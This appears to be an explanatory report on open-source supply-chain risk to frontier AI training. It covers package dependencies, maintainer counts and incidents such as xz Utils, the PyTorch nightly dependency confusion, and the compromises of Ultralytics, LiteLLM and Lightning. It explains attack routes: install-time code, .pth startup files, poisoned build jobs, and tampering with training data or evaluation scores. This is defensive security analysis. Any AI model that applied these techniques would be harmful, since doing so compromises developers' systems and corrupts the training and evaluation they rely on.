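# Small open-source packages as a way to compromise frontier AI training

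## How does outside code get into model training and evaluation?

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. Developers set the weights by training the model. A program feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then evaluate the model by running it on standard questions and tasks and scoring the answers. Training and evaluation both take a lot of software, much of which comes as open-source packages, bundles of code that other people publish for free and that an engineer can install with one command.

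Anyone who gains control of such a package can put hostile code into its next release, and everyone who installs that release runs the code on their machines. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack. It matters more than usual for frontier labs (the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models) because their machines hold very expensive weights and run the jobs that shape how the next model behaves.

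*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code of 52 open language models and found 482 different packages. Of these, 94 are included with Python and 388 come from third parties. About 60% of the 482 appeared in only one repository, while a few, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch, appeared in more than 40. The count covers only the packages each repository imports directly, not the other packages those depend on. The repositories are also fairly old, with an average date of 2021.

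Frontier labs publish little about their internal toolchains, and none has released a full list of the packages behind a flagship model. Even among models that anyone can download, the code is often missing. Liu and colleagues did not use the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a systematic source because most models there have no accessible source repository. Outsiders therefore have to infer much of this from incident reports and from the few projects that release everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model for AMD hardware and comes with training code, configurations and evaluation protocols. Open code is decent evidence of what kinds of packages the work requires, but much weaker evidence of what any particular lab has installed, since a large lab can write its own replacements.

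### One training run, from web page to score

The easiest training run to follow is that of Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly every step. Getting from the start of training to an evaluated 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The run was small by frontier standards, but it went through the usual stages.

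Outside code first enters when developers collect and clean data. Ai2 took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used a package called Resiliparse to strip the page markup and keep the text. Filters then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. One filter used fastText, a small text-classification library from Meta, to keep only English. Removing duplicates cut the total to 9.7 billion. Ai2 processed academic PDFs with different tools, including the language detector Lingua. A second fastText classifier gave each web document a quality score, which the team used to decide what to drop and what to repeat, up to seven times for the best material.

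Next, a tokenizer splits the text into short chunks and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, because models take numbers as input. Ettinger and colleagues used a tokenizer derived from OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary. OpenAI distributes that vocabulary through a package called tiktoken; Hugging Face's tokenizers and Google's SentencePiece are common alternatives. A data loader then reads the tokenized files, puts them in order and sends them to the chips. PyTorch includes a data loader, Hugging Face's datasets package is also popular, and many projects build their own on top of the numerical library NumPy.

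The training framework is the code that trains the model. Ai2 uses OLMo-core, which runs on top of PyTorch. Other developers use similar frameworks, such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. According to Ai2's *Installation* page, users should install PyTorch first, then OLMo-core, then whichever optional packages they need. These include flash-attn and TransformerEngine for faster attention (the step in which the model relates words to one another), Liger-Kernel for saving memory, and torchao for training with 8-bit numbers. The packages come from several organisations. The list varies even within Ai2's project, as the installation page lists grouped_gemm for one type of model, while the front page of the *OLMo-core* repository lists megablocks.

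During the run the framework saves checkpoints, copies of the weights that let training resume after a crash. OLMo-core writes them while training continues, and it can convert them to and from the format of Hugging Face's Transformers library. PyTorch's save function and the safetensors package are the usual ways to write checkpoints. A run also reads checkpoints often, after crashes, at the start of each new stage, and whenever someone wants to test or merge intermediate versions.

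Developers evaluate models throughout development, not only at the end. Ai2 uses its own evaluation suite, OLMES. Other widely used suites are EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Ettinger and colleagues chose their mixture of training data by training many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and using their scores to predict which mixture would work best at full size. A wrong score at that point would have changed the large model's training data.

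### What one install command brings in

A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to run, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. Suppose a training script needs only tiktoken:

```
training script
└── tiktoken
    ├── regex
    └── requests
        ├── certifi
        ├── charset-normalizer
        ├── idna
        └── urllib3
```

The engineer typed one name and got seven packages. Tiktoken is a direct dependency of the script, and the other six are transitive dependencies, which the engineer may never have heard of. The upper part of the tree comes from tiktoken's configuration file, *pyproject.toml*. The Linux distribution Debian keeps a copy of the file for version 0.12.0, which lists regex and requests as requirements. It also lists setuptools, wheel and setuptools-rust, which only people building tiktoken from source need. Those three don't appear in the tree,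 though their code helps produce the files that everyone else installs.

The packages come from a registry, a public site that stores releases for download. Python's main registry is PyPI, and the standard tool for installing from it is pip. JavaScript, which many developer tools are written in, has npm. The people who look after a package are its maintainers, and anyone with that role on a PyPI project can upload new releases. PyPI does not review the code before a release goes live, so the main safeguard is control over who can upload.

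That control depends on a publishing credential. Traditionally this is a password or an API token, a long string of characters that works until someone revokes it, so a thief can keep using a stolen token until the owner notices. PyPI also offers "trusted publishing", in which an automated release job proves its identity and receives a token that expires after 15 minutes. About 45,000 projects had set this up by November 2025, according to PyPI (2025). Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token, but the release job can still publish, so the package's security now depends on the security of that job.

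The release an engineer gets depends on how the requirement is written. Tiktoken 0.12.0 sets a version range for the requests package, 2.26.0 or later. IBM's *tiktoken-0.14.0 metadata and description* lists no version limits for either dependency. In both cases, a fresh installation can pull in a brand-new release of requests without anyone at the lab choosing it.

The alternative is pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or to a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Pinning tiktoken alone would do little, because the versions of its dependencies, regex and requests, could still change. A lockfile solves this by recording exact versions, and often hashes, for the whole dependency tree. pip's *Secure installs* page describes a strict mode in which pip installs nothing unless every package in the tree has both an exact version and a hash. The hash protects against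 tampering at the source only if it comes from the user's own file, not from the registry along with the download.

Pinning a dependency to an exact version can keep a vulnerable version in use. StarCoder, an open code-writing model, pinned exact versions of tqdm and transformers, and Liu and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in both. Across the models with dependency files, 19.8% of exact pins selected a vulnerable version, and 28.5% of version ranges allowed one. These flaws were accidental, so the figures are weak evidence of how well pinning works against an attacker who plants malicious code.

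### When the code runs, and what it can reach

A package's code can run at several points, some well before anyone uses the package for its intended purpose.

The earliest point where outside code can enter is the build system, the automated jobs that test, package and release software. Jobs on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, often use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. GitHub warns that one compromised action can access all the secrets configured on the repository and may be able to write to the repository. If those secrets include a publishing credential, the compromise can spread to everyone who installs the project's next release.

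Code can also run when a package is installed. Python packages come as wheels, which are ready-made archives that pip unpacks, or as source distributions, which must be built first. Building runs the package's own code with the permissions of the user installing it. On a laptop, that code may have access to login keys and cloud credentials. On a build machine, it may have access to whatever the machine can sign, store or deploy. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites Christopher Ariza's finding that 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still include the older kind of build script. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because pip normally picks a wheel when a suitable one exists. Packages with custom GPU code are a common exception, as many of them compile on the machine that will use them.

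For years npm ran packages' install scripts automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would block these scripts by default, along with the builds it used to start even when a package had no explicit script. The change took effect with version 12 in July (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Users can still allow scripts for packages they trust.

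A package can also run code every time Python starts. Python looks for configuration files ending in .pth among its installed packages and executes any line that begins with "import". A hostile release of LiteLLM, a package for calling many companies' models through one interface, used such a file in March 2026. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the code ran with every Python command on an affected machine, even commands unrelated to LiteLLM, and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server. On a training cluster, code like this could run inside every Python process that shares the installation.

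Python 3.18 will ignore the old import lines, but it seems unlikely to close this route, contrary to the handbook's prediction. The Python documentation's *site* page describes a replacement, files ending in .start, which also run code at every startup, whether or not the program uses the package. These files make startup code easier to spot because each entry has to name a specific function, but packages can still include it.

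A package's code normally runs when a program imports the package. In April 2026, two hostile releases of Lightning, a popular add-on for PyTorch, ran hostile code in a background thread on import, while the import itself finished normally. Imported code runs in the same process as the program that imported it, and Python does not isolate packages within a process. In a training job, hostile code could reach the weights and the current batch of data in memory, as well as any credentials the job uses to read from storage. In an evaluation job, it could reach the model's answers and the code that scores them.

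Finally, code can run when a program loads a file. Some checkpoint formats, most notably Python's pickle, can contain instructions as well as numbers. Those instructions run with the same access as the program that opened the file, even if every installed package is clean.

### Four kinds of harm

What hostile code does with this access can vary a lot, and evidence for one kind of harm is not evidence for the others.

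The most familiar threat is credential theft. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM took cloud credentials and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running jobs across many machines. The same code would have worked at any company with similar servers, whether or not it worked on AI. The damage comes later, when someone uses a stolen credential to get into another system or publish another hostile package.

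The theft of model weights, private training data, unreleased research code or other secrets is a loss in itself. Larger files are harder to steal unnoticed, because copying them out of a data centre takes time and network monitoring may detect the transfer. A password is a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up roughly 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per number, and frontier models are probably much larger.

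Training is altered when something changes the data, arithmetic or settings so that the finished model differs from the one its developers meant to make. This can happen without any data leaving the developers' systems. Even a small component can have a large effect. In Olmo 3's cleaning stage, the output of one fastText classifier helped determine which web pages were left out of the training data and which appeared in it seven times.

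Falsified evaluation results mislead developers about a model without changing the model itself. Labs use scores to pick training data, choose between checkpoints and judge whether a model is safe to release, so a false score can distort any of these decisions. The usual precautions are meant to prevent developers from tuning a model to its tests. Ettinger and colleagues kept four benchmarks unscored until release for this reason. That is good practice, but it would not reveal tampered scoring software if the same software scores the held-out tests.

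## How many of these packages depend on one person?

PyPI doesn't review new releases, so it matters a lot who can upload them. People often warn that many open-source packages depend on one person. The warning is broadly right, but people use it to mean two different things, and the counts change a lot depending on the meaning.

A package can have a single maintainer in two senses. The first is that only one account on the registry can release a new version, so nobody can release a fix if the account's owner disappears. The second is that one person does most of the work, such as writing code, reviewing other people's changes and answering bug reports. That person may be tired, and may welcome help from a stranger. A package can fit one sense and not the other. A company may have ten employees writing a package and one shared account for publishing it, while a hobby project with one active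 developer may still give publishing rights to two people who left years ago.

OmegaConf, a library for reading settings files, is a good example because Ai2's training framework OLMo-core requires it. The *omegaconf* page on ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about open-source packages, listed three PyPI maintainers around 2025. But OmegaConf's creator, Omry Yadan, had made 703 of the project's 1,039 commits (saved changes to the code), and one person had made all three commits of the most recent year. So about one person was working on the package, although three could publish it. OmegaConf was downloaded 31.7 million times in one month around the end of 2025, according to ecosyste.ms.

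Other sites give different numbers. Snyk's *omegaconf* page lists 40 maintainers, while DepScope's lists one. Snyk is probably counting contributors, since its figure is close to the number of people who have ever contributed code.

A project's contributor count is a poor guide to how many people do most of the work, as Nadia Eghbal pointed out in *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (Increment, 2019). The data-analysis library pandas listed over 1,400 contributors at the time, but four developers had made nearly half of its commits in 2018. Eghbal also cited a 2016 study of popular GitHub projects in which nearly half of all contributors had contributed only once.

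### Counts for PyPI and npm

The largest count comes from an August 2025 post by Josh Bressers on Open Source Security. Bressers used data from ecosyste.ms, which then covered 11.8 million open-source projects across many registries. About 7 million had one maintainer, and the number was unknown for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten of the projects with a known number had just one.

Most of those projects have few users, so Bressers also looked at npm packages with more than a million downloads that month. There were about 13,000, and about half had one maintainer. The pattern clearly changed only among packages with over a billion downloads, where one of the ten had a single maintainer. Bressers doesn't say which sense of "maintainer" these figures use. They probably count publishing accounts, since that is what ecosyste.ms shows on its package pages.

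The same person often maintains several packages. Bressers found over 4 million single-maintainer projects on npm but only about 900,000 people maintaining them, an average of more than four projects each. Attackers therefore have fewer people to target than there are packages, and stealing one maintainer's credentials can give them access to several packages.

For PyPI, the most detailed recent figures come from Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*. They collected data on 718,750 packages in February 2026 and asked which ones would matter most if their maintenance got better or worse. Each package received a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on commits and issue activity over the previous 90 days. They then calculated:

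impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages affected

The number of packages affected includes the package itself and everything that depends on it, directly or through other packages. If 50,000 packages are affected and the score is 3, raising the score to 10 has an impact of 7 × 50,000, or 350,000, and letting it fall to 0 has an impact of −150,000. Tsakpinis and colleagues ranked all packages by each kind of impact and took enough from the top of each list to cover 80% of the total impact. The combined list had only 730 packages, about 0.1% of PyPI.

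Of these 730 packages, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer. But Tsakpinis and colleagues counted maintainers by who owned the package's GitHub repository. This matches neither of the two senses. They counted one maintainer if a personal account owned the repository, and the organisation's members if an organisation owned it, whether or not those members worked on the package. By this rule OmegaConf had one maintainer while it was under Yadan's personal account, despite the three accounts on PyPI.

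The study's method of choosing packages probably raises the figure too. In a post about the study, Nesbitt, who runs ecosyste.ms, noted that the packages at the top of the improvement ranking, including six, pyyaml and idna (which is installed with tiktoken), had maintenance scores of zero. A package at zero has the most room to improve, so the ranking favours quiet packages, many of which are finished and need little work. Only 204 of the 730 were on the list of packages where an end to maintenance would do the most damage. Small, quiet packages are probably more often one-person projects than the most heavily used packages in general.

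Tsakpinis and colleagues applied the same counting rule to packages that three funding programmes support. The single-maintainer share was 36.5% for Tidelift, 26.2% for GitHub Sponsors and 23.7% for the ecosyste.ms fund. A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two-fifths of the important packages on PyPI are each owned by one person's GitHub account. That is lower than the half that Bressers reported for popular npm packages, but the two figures count different things.

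Andrew Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernie's*, looked at both publishing rights and maintenance work. He took 8,606 heavily used packages from 16 package managers, including PyPI and npm, and checked the past year's activity in the 5,874 repositories behind them. He called a repository active if people were still regularly changing the code or had published a release, and dormant if there was little development but someone with write access had responded to issues or proposed changes. He called it dead if its owner had archived it, or if people had filed issues or proposed changes and nobody with write access had acted on any of them. He classed the rest as unknown because nobody had filed an issue or proposed a change.

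Overall, 48.8% of the repositories were active, 20.2% dormant, 12.1% dead and 18.9% unknown. PyPI did better than npm, with 335 of its 458 repositories active and 37 dead, compared with 578 active and 181 dead among npm's 1,599. The status of another 455 npm repositories was unknown, mostly because they hold tiny utilities that users have little reason to complain about.

Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had exactly one account with publishing rights. Nesbitt also found 156 dormant repositories where only one person with write access had done anything in the past year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first counts packages, while the second counts repositories and leaves out dead projects. In the later post, Nesbitt described the entire dormant fifth as "one tired person away" from being dead, but his data support that for only 156 of roughly 1,190 dormant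 repositories, or about 13%.

### Audits of AI software

Researchers who audit AI software have mostly studied questions such as whether it uses packages with known flaws and how projects depend on one another. Their results give some information about exposure but little about who controls the packages.

Liu and colleagues examined 52 language-model repositories. Of the 33 that had files listing their dependencies, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. The paper elsewhere gives the number of repositories with such files as 30, so the exact share is uncertain. The Transformers library was the worst case, with vulnerabilities in 18 of the 22 versions the repositories specified. Only 9 of the 52 repositories had merged a change addressing a vulnerability.

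A package can have many known vulnerabilities without being poorly run. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021 among the packages in the study, probably in large part because it is large and many people examine it. A tiny package with no reported flaws may simply be one that nobody has checked. Nesbitt argues that this lack of checking used to matter less, because few people would spend an afternoon auditing an obscure utility, but with AI tools an audit now takes very little effort.

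Liu and colleagues also found that 3.1% of the vulnerabilities had never been fixed. Projects with unfixed vulnerabilities had a median of 13,079 GitHub stars, compared with 63,144 for projects with fixed ones. This fits the idea that packages with less attention are fixed more slowly, although stars measure popularity, not the number of maintainers.

In *An Exploratory Study of Deep Learning Supply Chain* (2022), Tan, Gao and colleagues traced which public projects depended on TensorFlow and PyTorch, using data up to October 2019, before large language models took over the field. They started with each framework, found the projects that imported it, then the projects that imported packages from those, and so on. This gave 355,392 projects for TensorFlow and 136,507 for PyTorch.

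Few of these projects were packages that others could install. The PyTorch network contained 697 packages, and the TensorFlow network contained 1,022. Most projects imported the framework directly, and the chains were short, with at most six layers including the framework. But many projects could still depend on a small add-on. Tan and colleagues found that tensorboardX, which draws charts of training progress, accounted for 48% of the projects in PyTorch's third layer. A small package for matrix operations called block, hosted under its author's personal GitHub account, had 1,809 projects depending on it.

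### The dependencies of one training library

A training library's own list of requirements gives a more direct answer, at least for that library. Ai2 (2025) lists ten dependencies for OLMo-core 2.4.0, released in November 2025. Sorted by who controls them as of late 2026, they look like this:

| Who controls the package | Packages |
|---|---|
| Foundation | torch, safetensors |
| Ai2 itself | cached-path, bettermap |
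| One person | omegaconf |
| Ownership not established | numpy, requests, packaging, rich, importlib_resources |

Five of the ten packages are unsorted, so the share that depends on one person is between one in ten and six in ten. The top of that range is very unlikely because the list includes NumPy, which has a large group of contributors. The list also covers only direct dependencies, so it omits packages like PyYAML, which OmegaConf brings in. PyYAML is one of the packages with a maintenance score of zero in the PyPI study.

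Packages also change owners. Safetensors belonged to Hugging Face when Ai2 released this version of OLMo-core, but it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A lab that sorted its dependencies only once would soon have an outdated list.

Hydra, a package closely related to OmegaConf, moved in the other direction, from a company to one person. It is a tool for configuring complex programs, and more than 40,000 public repositories depend on it directly. Yadan started it at Facebook in 2019 and left at the end of 2021. According to *Hydra's next chapter* (Yadan, 2026), a small team at the company kept it going for a while, but its members moved on and development slowed. In August 2026 Yadan announced that Meta had transferred the repository, the website and the PyPI packages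 to him.

Hydra moved from a company with thousands of engineers, almost none of whom were working on it, to one person who was. Yadan had already returned to maintaining both Hydra and OmegaConf and had substantially cut the number of open issues. He also plans to move OmegaConf from his personal account to a GitHub organisation. That could change the number of maintainers counted by a study based on repository ownership, even if he kept doing the same work.

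### xz Utils

The clearest example of someone exploiting an overworked maintainer is the attack on xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. Many servers that run Python have it installed, although it isn't a machine-learning package and a Python lockfile wouldn't normally list it.

For years Lasse Collin maintained xz largely alone and without pay. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, which investigators widely believe were fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited capacity and that xz was a hobby project. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work, gained the right to change the code directly, and first published a release in March 2023.

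On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor, which was also in version 5.6.1, released on 9 March. On affected systems, the backdoor interfered with the program that handles remote logins and would have let someone with the right secret key run commands on the machine. Part of the code that activated it was in the release files but not in the public repository, so reading the repository alone would not have revealed the whole attack.

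Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to xz and reported it publicly on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then several test and frequently updated versions of Linux had included the malicious code, but most stable versions had not. Freund wasn't auditing xz, and it's hard to say how long the backdoor would have gone undetected if it had slowed logins less.

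The xz case is strong evidence that a lone, overstretched maintainer is a weakness. It also shows that counting maintainers can mislead as a measure of safety, because Jia Tan's takeover raised the number from one to two. A survey taken in 2023 could have stopped listing xz as a single-maintainer project just as the danger was growing. Nesbitt points out in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* that the project looked healthier during the takeover because the attacker was doing much of the work.

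The same thing had happened more quickly with event-stream, an npm package, in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, gave control to a volunteer who had emailed to offer help, and the volunteer added code that stole bitcoin wallets. Tarr defended the decision by saying that npm developers commonly shared publishing rights. According to Increment, he cited a popular 2013 blog post that advised maintainers to give write access to anyone who sent them a change. People had recommended sharing access this way so that packages wouldn't depend on one person.

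### People or credentials?

Some of the most sensitive training packages have an organisation behind them rather than one person working alone. Companies back tiktoken, tokenizers and SentencePiece, and a foundation hosts safetensors and PyTorch. An attacker targeting tokenization or checkpoint loading through these packages would have to deal with organisations that have paid staff.

But attackers can also steal the means to publish a package backed by an organisation. LiteLLM and Lightning both have companies behind them, and attackers published hostile releases of both in spring 2026. For this kind of attack, the number of credentials that can publish a release may matter more than the number of people who work on the code.

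Suppose that each publishing account has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. With n accounts, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each maintainer's account independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3% with three accounts and nearly 10% with ten. The 1% is only an illustration, and real accounts differ a lot in how well their owners protect them. But if any one of the accounts can publish alone, each added maintainer gives attackers another way in. Three well-protected accounts may still be safer than one poorly protected account.

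One account can also give access to several packages. PyPI lists Yadan's account on 28 projects, including OmegaConf and Hydra's main package. It also lists one Ai2 account on OLMo-core, its dependencies cached-path and bettermap, and several other packages, including dolma, a toolkit for preparing training data. Someone who took over that account might be able to change OLMo-core and both of those dependencies, which are installed together. Counting the three as separate institute-run packages would hide their shared reliance on one account.

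Organisations don't always use the safer ways of publishing either. Ai2 uploaded OLMo-core 2.3.0 to PyPI with twine, a standard upload tool, and did not use trusted publishing. The upload therefore probably relied on a long-lived API token, though that doesn't mean Ai2 handled the token carelessly.

An extra maintainer who is paying attention can notice a strange release, revoke a stolen token or publish a clean version while a colleague is asleep. Having only one account makes recovery harder if that account is lost, even though it makes theft less likely in the simple calculation above. Nesbitt found 110 published security advisories in his set with no fixed version. In other cases, somebody writes a fix but it never reaches users because the only person able to publish it has gone.

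The number of people working on a package is therefore most useful for predicting neglect, slow repairs and takeovers like that of xz. To assess the risk from stolen passwords and tokens, a lab would do better to check which accounts and release jobs can publish each package in its lockfile, and how many other packages each can publish. Outsiders can see only part of this, because PyPI shows a project's maintainers and whether a release came through trusted publishing, but not how many API tokens those maintainers have created or where they keep them.

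## Which machine-learning packages have been compromised, and how?

Between December 2022 and October 2026, attackers got malicious code into installations of at least six machine-learning packages, one of them twice. Five of these seven attacks came in 2026. None appears to have involved a slow takeover like that of xz Utils. Where it is clear how the attackers got in, they exploited a package name, an insecure build job or a stolen credential.

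PyPI usually quarantines a compromised package, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. The time between upload and quarantine is only a rough measure of exposure, because a machine that has already installed the release stays infected and a stolen password stays useful until its owner changes it.

### PyTorch nightly and Ultralytics

The attack on PyTorch in December 2022 required no access to PyTorch's accounts or code. PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds, which contain the newest changes before a proper release. At the time, these builds depended on torchtriton, a version of the GPU programming tool Triton. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own download server, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI. On 25 December someone registered it and uploaded a hostile package.

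People installing the nightly build had set pip to search both package indexes. pip doesn't prioritize one index over another, and it installed the copy from PyPI. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

The hostile package collected the machine's environment variables, its list of user accounts, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It ran only when a program imported Triton. The nightly build did not do this by default, so some people who installed the package probably lost no data. The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December, about five days after the upload. By then it had been downloaded more than 2,300 times. The team renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The uploader claimed to be doing security research, but demonstrating the weakness did not require taking people's SSH keys.

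In December 2024 an attacker got a cryptocurrency miner into version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics, a library for training and running image-recognition models. The project's build system had an automated job that outsiders could trigger with text they controlled, such as the name of a branch (a separate line of changes to the code). The attacker used this job to run commands inside the build system and tamper with files that the release job later reused, so the published package contained the miner even though the source code on GitHub was clean. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which is mainly about later attacks, warns maintainers about this kind of job.

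Users noticed that the release on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub, and some who ran it on Google Colab had their accounts suspended for abuse. Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours. The maintainers released 8.3.42 as a fix, but the same build system put the miner in again, and that version stayed up for about an hour. Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using a PyPI token that Ultralytics had not revoked.

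The first two compromised Ultralytics releases came through trusted publishing and had provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and build job that produced a package. The records were accurate and helped investigators work out that the malicious code had entered during the build, but users couldn't tell from them that the build was unsafe.

A cryptocurrency miner is fairly harmless, and it is easy to detect because it uses a lot of processing power. The same access would have let the attacker publish malicious code that was much harder to detect.

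### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8: an attack through a security scanner

Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM supports over 100 models and is present in 36% of cloud environments, presumably those that Wiz, a cloud security company, can see. A program needs a key from each company whose models it calls, so a machine running LiteLLM often has several credentials worth stealing.

The attackers started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities and that many projects run automatically as part of their build. On 19 March 2026 they moved the version labels in one of Trivy's GitHub repositories to point to a hostile release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. That release collected credentials wherever it ran.

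LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three mistakes that let the attackers get from there to PyPI. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build fetched a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two registries for Docker images, which are bundles of a program and everything it needs to run.

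Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have prevented the compromise. A pinned scanner would not have changed until LiteLLM chose to update it, a scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to the publishing token, and a token that expired within minutes would have been hard to use days later.

The attackers used the stolen token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI on 24 March. Dholakia and Jaff said that no malicious code reached the main branch of the project's repository, so anyone who checked the public source would have found nothing wrong. The official Docker image was also unaffected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

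Version 1.82.7 ran its hostile code when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server, which companies run as a shared gateway to models. Version 1.82.8 added the .pth startup file described earlier. The code looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and passwords. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which is a particular worry for AI developers because many of them use Kubernetes to manage training jobs.

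A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch had just installed LiteLLM when his computer ran out of memory and froze. Snyk explained that the startup file launched a new Python process, which read the startup file and launched another, and so on. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and reported it. The official advisory credits him as the reporter. Schaumann (2026) copied it to a security mailing list the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. The attack affected thousands of machines and, like the xz backdoor, was discovered because one person's computer behaved oddly.

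The attackers also tried to keep the news from spreading by using a LiteLLM maintainer's GitHub account to close the public report of the problem. Users normally look to a maintainer's account first for confirmation, and the attackers controlled this one for several hours. FutureSearch noted that hundreds of automated accounts were burying the discussion in spam. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* adds that the attackers defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories, wiped 182 personal ones and made 70 private repositories public.

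### How long were the March releases available?

Published estimates of the time between upload and quarantine range from about 40 minutes to nearly three hours. Dholakia and Jaff put the first upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine about 40 minutes later. Wiz puts the upload at about 08:30 and the quarantine at 11:25. PyPI, the registry, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report coming 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

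These figures can't all be right. PyPI's total would put the quarantine at 13:11 if the upload was at 10:39, or the upload at 08:53 if the quarantine was at 11:25. The widely repeated figure of 46 minutes equals the gap between LiteLLM's upload time and Wiz's quarantine time.

The download numbers favour PyPI's total. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the hostile versions, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions. The two windows give very different rates:

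119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

119,000 ÷ 46 minutes ≈ 2,590 a minute

The rate for the longer window is a little under half of LiteLLM's normal traffic, which makes sense if about half of users automatically get the newest version. The rate for the shorter window is well above the normal traffic for all versions combined. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports a separate count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That count may cover only part of the time the releases were available, in which case it doesn't contradict PyPI's.

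So 2 hours and 32 minutes is the best estimate, though the clock times remain in doubt. Anyone searching old logs for an infected installation should use a wider window, from 08:30 to 16:00 UTC. In its notice, LiteLLM treats everything up to 16:00 as affected, because it and PyPI had finished deleting the files by then.

### Who did the March attack affect?

PyPI inferred from the download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version without a pin. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM did not pin it tightly enough to exclude the hostile versions. Some of the people affected may have installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it.

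The number of victims can't be inferred from the 119,000 downloads, because a build system may download the same package afresh for every job, and one busy company can account for thousands. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported in August that the compromised releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. That is more pipelines than PyPI counted downloads, so the figure may include pipelines whose secrets an infected machine could reach, as well as those that installed LiteLLM themselves. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, was one of the companies affected.

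Investigators linked the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began with Trivy, then moved to npm packages and to software from the security company Checkmarx. The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, on 27 March. PyPI explained that malware on a developer's machine steals publishing tokens, which the attackers use to put malware in more packages and steal more tokens.

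LiteLLM was one of many targets, and most of the others had nothing to do with AI. Trend Micro found that the campaign didn't specifically target AI infrastructure, and describes AI systems as high-value collateral. This should reassure AI labs only a little, because malware that takes every credential it finds will also take theirs.

### Xinference, Lightning and mistralai

Three more attacks followed in the next two months.

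Xinference is a tool for running open models on one's own servers. After malicious releases of it appeared in April 2026, TeamPCP was suspected but denied responsibility. A criminal group's denial is weak evidence, but researchers had already published detailed analyses of TeamPCP's code, so an imitator would have had plenty to copy. A company that installed the malicious package has to replace the same credentials whoever was responsible.

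Lightning matters more for training because it handles much of the routine code around PyTorch, such as running the training loop, saving checkpoints and spreading work across several chips. The hostile versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, also appeared in April. Their malicious code ran in the background on import. Training scripts usually import their framework in the first few lines, so the malicious code would have been running before training began.

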